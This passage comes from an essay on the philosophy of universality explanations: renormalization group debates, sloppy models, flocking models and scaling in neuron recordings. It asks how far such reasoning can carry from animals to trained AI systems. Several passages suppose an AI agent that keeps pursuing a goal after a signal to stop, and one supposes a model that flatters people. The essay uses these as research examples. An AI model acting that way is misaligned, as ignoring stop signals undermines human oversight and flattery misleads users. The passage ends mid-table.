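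The rolling example supports Povich less than it seems to. Roundness explains why the objects roll, but not how fast. A solid ball rolling without slipping accelerates at 5/7 of the rate of a frictionless sliding block, and a thin hollow ball at 3/5. The difference comes from how the mass is distributed, since total mass and radius cancel out. Someone who saw only that both balls were round would wrongly predict equal speeds. For everyday rolling, we can skip showing that other details are irrelevant because we already know enough mechanics. Franklin makes the general point that this demonstration can stay implicit when the irrelevance is obvious, but is an important part of the explanation when it isn't.

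Povich holds that a model explains by accurately representing the features on which an outcome depends, whether or not the dependence is causal. A good explanation therefore tells us what would have happened if things had been different. For example, if a fluid's molecules were rods that tended to line up, the unmodified Navier–Stokes equations would fail. On this view, physicists use the renormalization group to discover the relevant features and show that they are relevant.

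Reutlinger (2016) similarly argues in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?* that physicists explain shared critical exponents in a familiar way, by identifying properties that very different systems have in common. For fluids and magnets, these are the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter.

Batterman answers that citing dimension and symmetry as the explanation only restates what needs explaining, because calling critical behaviour universal already means that it depends only on dimension and symmetry. Lange had quoted Fisher's remark that a good model, like a good caricature, emphasises the most important features. Batterman agrees that Fisher was writing in favour of common features there, but asks what makes those features the important ones.

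Rodriguez distinguishes two explanations that this debate tends to conflate. The first explains why a particular fluid has β = 0.326 by noting that it has three dimensions and a one-component order parameter, and that all such systems have this exponent. This assumes that the universality class exists, while the second explanation shows why it exists. Reutlinger's list of common features is enough for the first explanation, but the second also requires the calculation.

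The case of water provides another argument for Batterman's position. Fluids lack the exact up-down symmetry of a magnet, and physicists can treat the two as sharing it only because they can show that the fluid's asymmetry does not affect the exponents.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Batterman does not deny that fluids and magnets share features, and Povich does not deny that physicists needed the renormalization group to find out which features mattered. They disagree mainly about which part to call the explanation. The finished explanation does cite shared features, as Batterman's critics say, but Batterman is right that citing them explains nothing until someone has shown that they are sufficient.

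### Whether the explanation is causal

In 2000 Batterman also argued that the explanation could not be causal, because a causal explanation gives the detailed workings of a mechanism and the renormalization group discards them. Reutlinger, in *Why Is There Universal Macro-Behavior?* (2014), agrees that the explanation is not causal but rejects this argument, because a causal explanation can leave out detail. Economists, for example, explain a rise in price by citing causes, yet they ignore most of the psychology and all of the physiology of the buyers.

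In a different argument, Reutlinger concludes that the explanation is mathematical. He divides it into three parts: the Hamiltonian, a function that gives the energy of a system's interacting components; the transformation that coarse-grains the Hamiltonian; and the flow of different Hamiltonians to one fixed point. Only the Hamiltonian contains causal information. The other two parts, which explain why different systems agree, relate mathematical functions, and functions do not come before one another in time as events do. He compares the explanation with Lange's example of a parent who fails to share 23 strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by 3.

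Sullivan, in *Universality Caused* (2019), replies that abstraction is never an event in time. Replacing a detailed causal description with a simpler one is a step in reasoning, and the simpler description can still be about causes if it keeps a "causal tether", a connection to causal relations in the physical system. Sullivan argues that each coarse-grained Hamiltonian keeps one because it still represents the interactions in the sample, at a larger scale. The explanation of critical exponents would fail if the laws of physics were different, whereas the strawberries would be just as hard to share.

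Reutlinger had also doubted that a causal account could explain a likeness between systems with different mechanisms. Sullivan gives two examples of causal accounts that do. Golden moles and marsupial moles are not closely related, yet they have similar fur and claws and both lack sight, and biologists explain the likeness by their similar habitats. Helium and hydrogen balloons both drift toward the front of an accelerating aeroplane, and the higher air pressure at the back explains both cases.

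Sullivan's reply defeats the argument from timeless mathematics but does not prove that the explanation is causal, and Sullivan claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. The dependence on dimension is the hardest case for a causal reading because nobody can change the number of dimensions of space, but the number that matters is how many directions interactions connect the parts in. Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, note that a stack of magnetic layers counts as two-dimensional if spins in different layers don't interact. Cutting the interactions between layers would therefore change the exponents, which makes the dependence causal on accounts that define causes by what happens under manipulation.

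Which side of the dispute is right depends on the theory of causation we adopt. The answer makes little difference to deciding which systems belong to a universality class, because on either reading someone has to show what the critical exponents depend on.

### Infinite systems and reduction to microphysics

A critical fixed point has an infinite correlation length, which no real sample has. Batterman argues that the explanation therefore requires an infinite system, and that this prevents a reduction to microphysics. His claim is about explanation, and he accepts that microphysics correctly describes what fluids are made of. The philosopher Margaret Morrison goes further and treats the renormalization group as a source of physical information that an account of the particles cannot supply.

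The dispute depends largely on what the infinite limit is for. John Norton, another philosopher of physics, distinguishes an idealization, which describes a different and infinite system, from an approximation, which describes the real system inexactly. In the coin-toss example discussed earlier, the limit can serve as an approximation, since a Gaussian describes the sum of 1,024 fair tosses well without requiring us to suppose that there are infinitely many.

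Saatsi and Reutlinger grant, for the sake of argument, that physicists cannot explain universality without fixed points. They argue that we learn from the explanation how the exponents depend on the number of dimensions, the number of components of the order parameter and some general features of the interactions. Physicists use fixed points to discover these dependencies and to show that they follow from statistical mechanics. They can need fixed points for this work without fixed points being part of what they learn about the world. In any case, the description of a finite sample never reaches the critical fixed point.

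They also correct a common picture of what the renormalization group achieved. Mean-field theory had already predicted that very different materials would share exponents, but it predicted too much agreement, because it gave β = 1/2 in any number of dimensions. The puzzle was why universality is limited, since β is 1/8 for the Ising model in two dimensions and about 0.326 in three. An adequate explanation must therefore show which differences between systems matter and which do not.

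Franklin argues in *Universality Reduced* (2019) that this defence of reduction leaves out a step. The renormalization group can discard microscopic detail because a critical system looks similar at different scales, so a reductionist must explain that similarity in microscopic terms. Franklin gives a rough account for fluids. At the critical point, turning liquid into vapour takes no latent heat and the compressibility is infinite, so nothing stops bubbles from growing, and they can form at every size up to that of the vessel. In a magnet, patches of reversed spins can grow in the same way. In both cases the large-scale pattern follows from interactions between neighbouring parts. A real sample looks similar only over a limited range of scales, and Franklin treats exact scale invariance as an approximation that makes the mathematics manageable.

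Franklin admits that the account is qualitative. It explains why there are fluctuations of every size but does not yield an exponent. Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Simulations of finite lattices give the exponents to four or five digits, and the corrections shrink in a regular way as the lattices grow. Hansen and Manolescu's theorem bounds the difference between two kinds of lattice when the spacing between sites is finite. In these cases, mathematicians and physicists can measure or bound the error from taking the limit, as we would expect of an approximation.

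The infinite limit therefore does not block reduction. But Batterman's original point still holds, because deriving each material's behavior separately from its microscopic details would not explain why the materials behave alike. Franklin accepts this, and thinks that physicists should keep the higher-level explanation because it is simpler and applies more widely. In his view, reduction requires only that each step of that explanation be justified in terms of the parts.

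### A gap between two versions of the method

In a 2018 article, Franklin raises a more practical difficulty, arguing that only one of the two forms of the renormalization group, the field-theoretic form, explains universality. Real-space methods, the other form, group the spins on a lattice, as in Kadanoff's blocks. Field-theoretic methods start from a smooth quantity φ(x), such as the local magnetization or the local difference in density, and an energy that contains powers of φ.

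He objects that real-space methods start from a model designed for magnets. They can show that interactions between next-nearest neighbours don't affect a magnet's exponents, but this result does not cover water. Dividing a fluid into cells that are either full or empty does connect it to the magnet model. (Physicists also call this cell model a lattice gas, but it is not the automaton with moving particles.) However, the connection does not come from the renormalization group, and the cells leave out some of the ways a molecule can move.

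The field-theoretic method is more general. It starts with an energy that contains φ², φ⁴ and a term for how sharply φ varies from place to place. We can then ask what happens if a material's energy also contains φ⁶, φ⁸ or higher powers. In d dimensions, a term with φ^p is relevant if

p − d(p − 2)/2

is positive and irrelevant if it is negative.

| Term | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
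| φ² | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| φ⁴ | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| φ⁶ | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| φ⁸ | 2 | −1 | −4 | −7 |

In three dimensions, every power of φ above the sixth is irrelevant, and approximate calculations show that the sixth is too. The result covers any system with a suitable φ, whatever it is made of. In Franklin's terms, this is a common explanation, since it identifies what the systems share and shows that their other differences don't matter.

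Batterman replies that the field-theoretic method assumes what it should explain. An energy written in terms of φ already leaves out the molecules, and leaving out odd powers such as φ³ builds in the symmetry. Someone still has to show that water and magnets both lead to such an energy, which Fisher described as a task for separate studies. Also, in two dimensions every entry in the table is 2, so the rule counts every power as relevant. Yet the two-dimensional Ising model is one of the best-established cases of universality, so the rule cannot be the whole explanation.

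Franklin concedes that nobody knows how to write down the extra terms that distinguish one real fluid from another or from a magnet. He relies instead on cases where physicists have linked a term to a material property, such as the slight bias toward one axis that moves a magnet from iron's universality class to water's. But that term is relevant, so linking it to a property gives only indirect evidence about the irrelevant terms.

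Each side has found a real gap in the other's preferred method. Nobody has traced realistic descriptions of water and of a magnet, step by step, to the same fixed point. The case that they belong to the same universality class is still very strong, because it combines the field-theoretic argument with a well-defined order parameter in each material and exponents that agree across measurement, simulation and the bootstrap. The gap would be much more serious for a new system if a similar outcome were the only evidence that it belonged to the class.

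### What it takes to add a new system

On a common-features account, someone who proposes that a new system belongs to an existing class must name a feature, show that the new system has it, and show that the outcome depends on it. On Batterman's account, they must show that the differences between the new system and the old members do not affect the outcome. These are largely two approaches to the same task, because a shared feature is sufficient only if the remaining differences don't interfere. A similar outcome is not enough to meet either requirement. If Franklin's traveller crossed a border and saw another child sleeping with their head down, the traveller could not tell from that alone whether the reason was the same in both countries.

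Batterman and Rice's second example shows how this can go wrong outside physics. The biologist Ronald Fisher explained in 1930 why many species have about equal numbers of males and females. If males are scarce, newborn males have better mating prospects than newborn females, so parents inclined to have sons leave more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. The same happens in reverse if females are scarce. When sons and daughters take equal parental resources to raise, the ratio settles at one to one. Batterman and Rice place all such populations in one class, despite their different mating habits. Povich observes that they do not say what mathematical method would replace the renormalization group here, and that sons and daughters take equal resources in sheep and mule deer but not in bees.

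A biologist who found equal numbers of males and females in a new species could not conclude from this that Fisher's explanation applied. In mammals, half of all sperm carry an X chromosome and half a Y, which produces roughly equal numbers of each sex at conception even without any current selection on the ratio. If sons came to require twice as much parental investment as daughters, the chromosomes alone would keep the ratio at one to one, whereas Fisher's argument predicts that the population would move toward two daughters for each son, provided that parents varied genetically in the ratio they produced. To decide between the two explanations, the biologist would have to study parental investment and inheritance.

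The same applies to an animal and an AI agent that both keep pursuing a goal after a signal to stop. Researchers could support a shared explanation by identifying a common cause, such as a history of being rewarded only for finished tasks, and showing that removing it changes the behaviour in both. Alternatively, they could show that the differences between the animal and the agent don't affect the behaviour. Kadanoff's λ had to provide a complete path from one material to the other, and Franklin complains that nobody has constructed such a path even from a fluid to a magnet.

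In his 2000 article, which Povich quotes, Batterman applied the idea to minds. He asked readers to suppose that physics had found that only two parameters are relevant to pain in humans, reptiles and Martians. He argued that this discovery would explain how such different creatures can all feel pain. The explanation depends on the supposed discovery, and nobody has found such parameters. Watching a human and a reptile both pull away from a flame would not reveal them.

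## Explanations of insensitivity to detail that need no critical point

Batterman's example about pain addressed the question of how very different things can obey the same law, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor had asked about every science except physics. Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) used the example of Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Money can be shells on a string, printed paper or a signature on a cheque, which have nothing interesting in common physically. Fodor accepted that all of them obey physics, and that the laws of economics and psychology have exceptions because some physical forms fail to produce the expected result.

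In 1997 Fodor admitted that he did not know why such laws exist. Loewer (2009) takes up this puzzle in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, asking why the motions of vast numbers of particles settle into patterns stable enough for other sciences to study. Batterman proposed universality as the general answer. But economists and psychologists rarely have a critical point or an agreed way to coarse-grain their subject, so the similarities they study may need other explanations.

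### Selection, design and physical constraint

In 1992 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned Fodor's puzzle into an objection. Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a geologist tests a thousand pieces of jade and all happen to be jadeite, the geologist learns little about nephrite. Kim argued that, likewise, if pain is one physical state in humans and another in octopuses, a finding about human pain gives no reason to expect the same in an octopus. The same objection applies to using records of animal behaviour as evidence about AI systems.

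Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, replies that things with different physical forms can be alike because natural selection, learning and conscious design all keep whatever does a job, largely regardless of how it does it. Pens differ in material and mechanism, but we can safely predict that the next one will not dissolve in ink. Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, makes a similar argument about selection.

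Block adds a constraint he calls the Disney Principle. A real thinker needs more structure than the teacups that think and talk in Disney films. Similarly, an eye needs a transparent material to let light through, and few materials are suitable. If there are only a few ways to build something, selection has to use one of them, so the results may share features that were not selected for. Block guesses that a thinker might have to work either by explicit rules, like a conventional computer program, or through a network of adjustable connections. He admits that nobody knows how tight the constraints on thinking are.

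This account predicts that creatures will be alike in some properties but not in others. During the Second World War, pilots in unpressurized aircraft felt pain in teeth that dentists had earlier treated without local anaesthetic. Pressure changes in the sinuses apparently revived the old pain. Selection is very unlikely to have favoured this effect, so Block would not expect it in a creature whose pain had a different physical basis. Similarly, some people who have lost a hand feel it being touched when someone touches their cheek, because the areas for the hand and the face are next to each other in the sensory cortex. There would be no reason to expect this illusion in a creature whose sensory areas were arranged differently.

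Block's best example of a property that should carry over comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. An animal that has learned to respond to one colour will also respond to similar colours, but less often. Shepard found that the probability of a response falls exponentially with distance in a space that represents how similar the stimuli seem. If it halves over one unit of distance, it falls to a quarter over two units and an eighth over three. This held for pigeons judging colours and for people judging Morse code. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build in this curve, given a few simple assumptions about the creature's needs and surroundings. Block therefore expects even an all-purpose artificial intelligence to show it.

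That inference from animals to machines works because the curve follows from the task. Block concedes that most results in experimental psychology don't follow from the task in this way. He also shows how easily such reasoning goes wrong, as when it predicts that pain will distract every creature that feels it because distraction makes the creature deal with the cause. Someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle would do better to ignore the ankle, and people shift their legs to relieve discomfort without noticing. Unless we know what selection favoured, we can invent an explanation whether or not pain distracts.

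In *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It*, Godman (2014) argues that selection supports even less than Block hopes. If all we know about a set of states is that selection gave them the same function, we can infer little about them beyond that function. Godman cites Mark Couch's review of eyes that evolved separately. They all respond to light, but vision scientists already knew that, and few further generalizations hold across all of them. John Stuart Mill similarly distinguished horses, which share countless properties, from white things, which share only their colour.

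Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, adds that selection produces different structures with the same function, and that their differences later get in the way of general laws. For example, two enzymes might do the same job in a cell until a new poison blocks only one of them.

For AI, this means that gradient descent's resemblance to natural selection matters less than what it rewarded. A network trained to predict text and an animal whose ancestors competed to reproduce should be alike where both processes favoured the same ability. The account gives little reason to expect other similarities.

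Godman thinks copying supports richer inferences. A religion or a piece of folk wisdom keeps many of its features as people learn it from one another, because their versions have a common history, even though each brain may store it differently. Language models learn from human text, so they could acquire human habits in a similar way. If a model flattered people or bargained as humans do, copying would be an obvious explanation, and it would suggest other similarities to the people who wrote the text, but not to crows or chimpanzees.

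### When further detail makes no difference

Selection and copying explain how a likeness arose. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, instead defines what it means for detail not to matter, whatever the reason. Let E be an outcome, X a small set of large-scale variables and Y a much more detailed description of the same system. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if three things hold:

1. Some interventions on X change E.
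2. Some interventions on Y change E.
3. When an intervention holds X at a value x, changing Y in any way compatible with x leaves E the same. In symbols, E(x, y) = E(x, y′) for all y and y′ compatible with x.

Woodward's example is a pigeon trained to peck at red targets. E is whether it pecks, X is whether the target is red, and Y is the exact shade. The shade matters, because changing the target from scarlet to blue stops the pecking, but changing it from scarlet to crimson makes no difference, because the target is still red. Once we know X, knowing the shade doesn't help us predict whether the bird will peck, although the shade might still affect some other outcome, such as the response of a particular cell in the bird's eye.

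Conditional irrelevance is much stronger than multiple realizability, which requires only that a few different detailed states produce the same large-scale state. Woodward's third condition covers every detailed state compatible with x. Few real systems meet it perfectly, so he also allows weaker versions in which rare values of Y matter or the condition holds only over a limited range. For example, almost every arrangement of molecules with the same temperature, pressure and volume gives a gas the same large-scale behaviour, but a few peculiar arrangements do not.

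Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who observed that engineers can model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks because the two differ so much in length, energy and time scale. Franklin (2022), in *Explaining the Autonomy of the Special Sciences*, makes a similar case for nerve signals, which do not depend on the motions of individual ions across the cell membrane. Franklin holds that this independence is real even though physics can explain it.

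It is less clear how far this extends to minds. Woodward thinks it plausible that facts about neurons affect many kinds of behaviour even when all the psychological variables are held fixed. If so, a purely psychological description of an animal leaves out facts that affect its behaviour, and an AI system that fitted the same description could behave differently. *Autonomy generalised* develops a version of the idea in which the large-scale facts make only some of the details irrelevant, which seems to fit psychology better.

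A convenient summary can also be mistaken for a case of conditional irrelevance. The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* points out that people often prefer a simple causal claim, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, to one that specifies the type of cigarette and the number of years of smoking. People may use the simpler claim because it is easy to remember, even though the details it omits affect the risk.

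Woodward's definition suggests a direct test for the earlier example of agents that keep working after a signal to stop. Let X be how often finishing the task earned a reward. Experimenters could fix X and vary the network's size and architecture, then fix X in animals and vary the species. Even if neither change affected how long the agents kept working, animals and networks might still respond to X in different ways. A heater and an air conditioner both respond to a room's temperature, regardless of where the individual air molecules are, but the heater switches on in the cold and the air conditioner in the heat. The experimenters would therefore also have to compare animals and networks at the same values of X, which requires a measure of reward that means the same thing for both.

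### Sloppy models

Detail can also have an effect that is too small to notice. In 2013 Benjamin Machta, Ricky Chachra, Mark Transtrum and James Sethna argued that this is common in models with many parameters, and that it links the renormalization group to ordinary modelling in biology and elsewhere. They measured it with the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly a model's predictions depend on its parameters. If the model predicts values y₁, y₂ and so on, and each measurement has an independent random error of standard deviation σ, the entry for parameters θᵢ and θⱼ is

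gᵢⱼ = (1/σ²) Σₖ (∂yₖ/∂θᵢ)(∂yₖ/∂θⱼ).

Each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of parameters and has an eigenvalue λ. Moving the parameters a small distance s along an eigenvector changes the predictions by about s√λ, in units of σ. Modellers call a combination "stiff" if its eigenvalue is large and "sloppy" if it is small. In a sloppy model the eigenvalues spread over many powers of ten, so a few stiff combinations determine nearly everything the model predicts.

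A sum of two exponentials shows the effect with only two parameters. Suppose a sample contains equal amounts of two radioactive substances with decay rates θ₁ and θ₂, and a detector measures the total that remains:

y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t).

Suppose the true rates are 1 and 1.2, and the detector takes readings at times 1, 2 and 3 with an error of 0.01. The matrix then has eigenvalues of about 3,600 and 13. A one-unit step along the stiff combination raises the slower rate by 0.8 and the faster one by 0.6. The same step along the sloppy combination raises the slower rate by 0.6 and lowers the faster one by 0.8. The table shows the effect of a step of 0.1 in each direction.

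| Rates | y(1) | y(2) | y(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.2 (true values) | 0.669 | 0.226 | 0.077 |
| 1.08 and 1.26 (stiff step) | 0.623 | 0.196 | 0.062 |
| 1.06 and 1.12 (sloppy step) | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.076 |

The detector would easily reveal the stiff step but not the sloppy one. Its readings determine the stiff combination of the two rates to within about 0.02, but the sloppy combination only to within about 0.3, which is more than the difference between them. An experimenter could predict the total at time 2.5 very well without knowing either rate accurately.

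Machta and colleagues found the same compression in two models from physics. In the first, particles hop along a line with adjustable probabilities for jumps of different lengths. An observer can see the effect of each probability after one hop, but after many hops only a few combinations still matter, chiefly the average drift and the rate of spreading, for the same reason that only the mean and variance matter in a long series of coin tosses. In the second, the two-dimensional Ising model with extra couplings, an observer who sees only a coarse-grained pattern loses information about the irrelevant couplings but keeps it about the relevant ones. The hopping particles are not at a critical point, so parameter compression is more general than universality at critical points.

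Widely spread eigenvalues are common in biological models too. In 2007 Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues found them in all 17 published models of processes inside cells that they examined. This helps explain why such models can make good predictions when most of their parameters are poorly known.

But a sloppy combination of parameters is unimportant only for the predictions used to compute the matrix. At time 10, very little of either substance remains, and most of what remains is the slower-decaying one. The rates 1.06 and 1.12 then give a total 25 per cent lower than the true rates do. Two systems that agree closely in every ordinary test can therefore differ substantially in rare or extreme conditions, which are often what a risk assessor cares about.

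The eigenvalues also depend on how the modeller chooses and scales the parameters. A more serious limitation is that the method compares different parameter settings of one model. Applying it to an animal and a neural network would require a model that covers both and evidence that they differ only along its sloppy directions. Finding widely spread eigenvalues in a separate model of each would show only that each model has many unimportant parameters.

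### Renormalizing an equation

Okumura (2026), in *Predictive Renormalization-Group Theory of Universality Classes in Nonlinear Systems*, extends the renormalization group to systems whose change over time is described by an equation, such as spreading populations, growing surfaces and drops that break apart. Many of these systems approach a self-similar form, meaning that their profiles at different times lie on one curve after rescaling. Okumura treats that curve as a fixed point and asks which changes to the equation would leave the curve the same.

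Diffusion along a narrow tube is the simplest case. If H is the concentration of a dye, T the time and X the position, then

∂H/∂T = ½ ∂²H/∂X².

Whatever its initial shape, a small patch of dye approaches a Gaussian profile whose width grows as √T. Now suppose the real equation has an extra term. Rescaling lengths by a factor L multiplies the coefficient of that term by L^M. For diffusion in one dimension, Okumura's general formula for M reduces to

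M = 3 − (number of factors of H) − (number of derivatives with respect to X).

At long times L is large, so a term with negative M fades away.

| Extra term | M | Effect of doubling the length scale |
|---|---|---|
| H² | 1 | Doubles |
| H³ | 0 | Unchanged (marginal) |
| H⁴ | −1 | Halves |
| H ∂²H/∂X² | −1 | Halves |
| ∂⁴H/∂X⁴ | −2 | Falls to a quarter |

Molecules that destroy each other in pairs contribute a term in H², while a reaction that needs four molecules contributes one in H⁴. As the dye spreads and thins, meetings of four become so rare that they stop affecting the profile, but meetings of two continue to matter. A diffusion rate that depends on concentration contributes the term H ∂²H/∂X², whose effect also fades as the dye spreads.

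This method meets much of the earlier test for a shared universality class and gives the rate at which differences between equations shrink. It also predicts which untested equations belong to the same class. Mathematicians have already proved part of the result for diffusion, but Okumura says that most of the other classes are new, untested predictions. A negative M guarantees that a term fades only near the fixed point, and a strong enough term might prevent the system from getting there.

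The method starts from an equation, so it could apply to an animal and a network only if researchers could describe the relevant behaviour of both with equations in the same variables. That may be feasible for something like the spread of activity through a layer of cells or units, but it is hard to imagine for deception.

### Flocks and cells

Animals have provided some of the best-known candidates for universality outside ordinary matter. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* (Rice 2022) discusses active matter, which consists of units that use stored energy to move themselves. Examples include flocks of birds, schools of fish, colonies of bacteria and groups of migrating cells. In each, many units can start moving in the same direction without a leader.

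Tamás Vicsek and colleagues introduced a minimal model of this behaviour in 1995. Point particles move on a plane at constant speed. At each time step, every particle takes the average direction of all particles within a distance r, plus some random noise. The order parameter is the average velocity divided by the particles' common speed. It is near 0 when they move in random directions and near 1 when they move together. With many particles and little noise, the whole group comes to move in one direction.

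The model leaves out almost everything about birds and cells, including how they obtain energy, how they sense their neighbours and why they align. Rice argues that searching for common causes or mechanisms would therefore fail, and that the model explains the behaviour because it belongs to the same universality class as the real systems. This argument extends the account of minimal models that Rice developed with Batterman.

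Rice is right that the same simple rule reproduces the main pattern across a very wide range of sizes. The claim about a universality class needs more support. Rice defines such a class as a set of systems that behave similarly despite physical differences, which is a looser condition than sharing a fixed point. Vicsek and colleagues reported exponents of 0.45 ± 0.07 for the approach to the critical noise and 0.35 ± 0.06 for the approach to the critical density, but these came from simulations of the model, not from birds or cells. Errors that large would also make it hard to distinguish classes with similar exponents.

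In 2004 Guillaume Grégoire and Hugues Chaté reported simulations in which the transition in the Vicsek model becomes discontinuous when the system is large enough. A discontinuous transition has no critical point of the usual kind, so the critical exponents reported in 1995 may describe only small systems. Real flocks also spend much of their time well inside the ordered phase, where the transition matters less. Physicists have a separate theory of large-scale fluctuations in that phase, and measuring those fluctuations would better test whether flocks and cells share a universality class.

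Still, active matter is encouraging for anyone who hopes to compare animals and machines. A simple rule about local alignment can predict something about how groups move, even groups whose members have very little in common, but it provides no information about the members' goals.

### A robust phenomenon and a robust result

Vicsek's model raises the question of what a simulation can show about a real system, which the biologist Richard Levins considered in 1966. Every model of a population contains false simplifications, so he recommended building several models with different simplifications and looking for results that all of them share. In his phrase, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The philosopher William Wimsatt later broadened the idea to include agreement among instruments, experiments and theories. Michael Weisberg set out the procedure in 2006. A modeller finds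 a result that several models share, identifies their common structure, and states that this structure will produce the result if nothing interferes.

Weisberg's main example concerns pesticides. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the prey grow at rate r and the predators die at rate m. Let a be the rate at which predators catch prey, and b the number of new predators per prey eaten. The populations balance when there are m/(ab) prey and r/a predators. A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so the prey increase and the predators decline. Spraying an insect pest can therefore make it more common. For example, with r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, there are 500 prey and 100 predators. If the pesticide lowers r by 0.1 and raises m by 0.1, there are 600 prey and 90 predators.

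The simplest model assumes that prey would multiply without limit if there were no predators. If their food can support only 2,000 instead, the same pesticide changes the balance from 500 prey and 75 predators to 600 prey and 60 predators. These numbers differ from those in the simplest model, but the pesticide still leads to more prey and fewer predators.

This is robustness of a result across models. It differs from robustness of a phenomenon, in which a real outcome survives real changes in the system. The pesticide result could hold in every model ecologists have built and still fail on a farm where the predators have another source of food. Conversely, a phenomenon can be robust even if every existing model of it is wrong. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued against Levins in 1993 that if all the models share a false assumption, their agreement may merely reflect that assumption.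 Wimsatt had also warned that supposedly independent methods can share a source of error.

Sticker (2026), in *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation*, treats a regularity as a real feature of the world only if it has both kinds of robustness and yields correct predictions about conditions outside the original data. One of Sticker's examples of failure is a neural network that scores well on a benchmark but does badly when the data come from slightly different conditions. A similar problem can arise in AI evaluations, where a behaviour that recurs across many versions of one test may depend on something all the versions share.

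The distinction matters for claims that many agents share certain goals. If ten mathematical models of an agent all led to conflict over resources, the result would be robust. Applying it to a trained network would still require showing that the network has the structure the ten models share.

### How far each account reaches

The accounts support conclusions of very different strength about a system that nobody has tested.

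| Account | What makes detail irrelevant | What someone must check | What follows for a new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection or design | The process keeps whatever does the job | Whether it favoured the same function in both systems | Likeness in that function, and little else |
| Physical constraint | Only a few structures can do the job | Whether the alternatives really are few | Possibly deep likeness, but the constraints on thinking are unknown |
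| Copying | Content survives a change of medium | What the new system copied, and from whom | Likeness to the source in many respects |
| Conditional irrelevance | A few large-scale variables carry all the influence of the detail | Interventions that fix those variables and vary the rest, including the differences between the systems | A strong conclusion about one outcome, within the range tested |
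| Sloppy models | Most combinations of parameters barely affect the predictions | Whether one model covers both systems, and whether they agree in its stiff combinations | A strong conclusion about the predictions analysed, but not about others |
| Renormalized equations | Extra terms shrink as the scale grows | The equations of both systems, and the value of M for each extra term | The same exponents and profile, if both systems reach the fixed point |
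| Shared minimal model | A simple rule reproduces the pattern without the mechanism | Whether measured quantities agree in the real systems as well as the model | A weak conclusion from a similar pattern, and a stronger one from matching measurements |
| Robustness across models | The result survives changes in the assumptions | Whether the models are independent, and whether the new system has their common structure | The result should hold if the structure is present and nothing interferes |

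## Searches for universal behaviour in brain recordings and trained networks

Selection, copying and shared constraints can make two systems alike without giving them a common exponent. A shared exponent is a stronger likeness, and physicists have looked for this kind in living brains by coarse-graining recordings of neurons and checking whether the results approach a fixed point. Others have measured exponents in artificial networks, and a few have compared brains with these networks.

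### Pairing neurons by correlation

In a magnet, physicists can group spins by distance, starting with neighbours. Distance does not show which neurons to group first in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, because neurons there connect to cells all across the area that a microscope can record. Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018), in *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons*, instead grouped the most strongly correlated neurons first, because the most strongly correlated spins in a magnet are usually neighbours.

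The researchers recorded 1,485 cells in a patch of mouse hippocampus half a millimetre across while the mouse ran along a virtual track. They paired the two most correlated cells and added their activity together, then did the same with the most correlated pair from the remaining cells, until every cell had a partner. After rescaling the activity, they repeated the procedure on the pairs, then on the groups of four, and so on up to clusters of 256 cells or more.

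Meshulam and Bialek (2024), in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, report that several quantities followed power laws in the cluster size K. The variance of a cluster's activity grew as K^1.4, so doubling a cluster multiplied the variance by 2.6, compared with 2 for independent neurons and 4 for perfectly correlated ones. The probability that a whole cluster was silent fell as e^(−aK^0.88), whereas for independent neurons the exponent of K would be 1. Larger clusters also changed more slowly. The distribution of cluster activity settled into a roughly exponential shape and showed no sign of approaching a Gaussian, which suggests a fixed point other than that of the central limit theorem.

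The results were similar in three mice, even though their neurons do not correspond one to one. The exponent for silence averaged 0.87 and varied by only 0.015 between animals. *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (2018) reports agreement to within 10 per cent across the exponents. This is impressive for a brain, but neighbouring classes of magnet differ by only about 6 per cent in the exponent ν, so two systems could agree to within 10 per cent and still belong to different classes.

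Meshulam and Bialek also describe two wider searches. In 2023 Morales and colleagues found the same kinds of scaling in sixteen regions of the mouse brain, using electrodes instead of a microscope. In 2024 Munn and colleagues compared how the variance grows in worms, fruit flies, zebrafish, mice and macaques, and found similar results. The worm's neurons produce graded voltages instead of the sharp pulses of other animals, so the similarity holds despite a large difference in how the neurons signal. However, only some of these recordings distinguished single neurons. The variance is also a weak test, because in a simulated model of spreading activity it follows something close to a power law even away from the model's critical point.

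A stronger test would use relations between exponents, as Kadanoff did for magnets. Within each cluster, Meshulam and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances of the independent patterns of activity. The eigenvalues fell with rank as a power law with exponent 0.71. In a magnet at its critical point, the exponent for the variance equals 1 plus the eigenvalue exponent, which gives 1.65 for the three-dimensional Ising class. By the same relation, the mouse's variance exponent should be 1.71, but the measured value is 1.40. The relation assumes that all sites are equivalent, which neurons are not, so the mismatch does not rule out a fixed point. However, the neural exponents lack one of the checks that made the case for magnets convincing.

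### The objection from hidden inputs

In *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems*, Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman (2020) obtained similar scaling from simulated neurons that do not interact. Their model has 1,024 neurons, each either active or silent, and ten hidden inputs that fluctuate over time. Every neuron responds to all ten inputs with its own random strengths, and half of the neurons also respond to the position of a simulated mouse. The inputs might represent the animal's arousal or head position, neither of which the experimenters controlled.

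| Exponent | Mouse recording | Model with hidden inputs |
|---|---|---|
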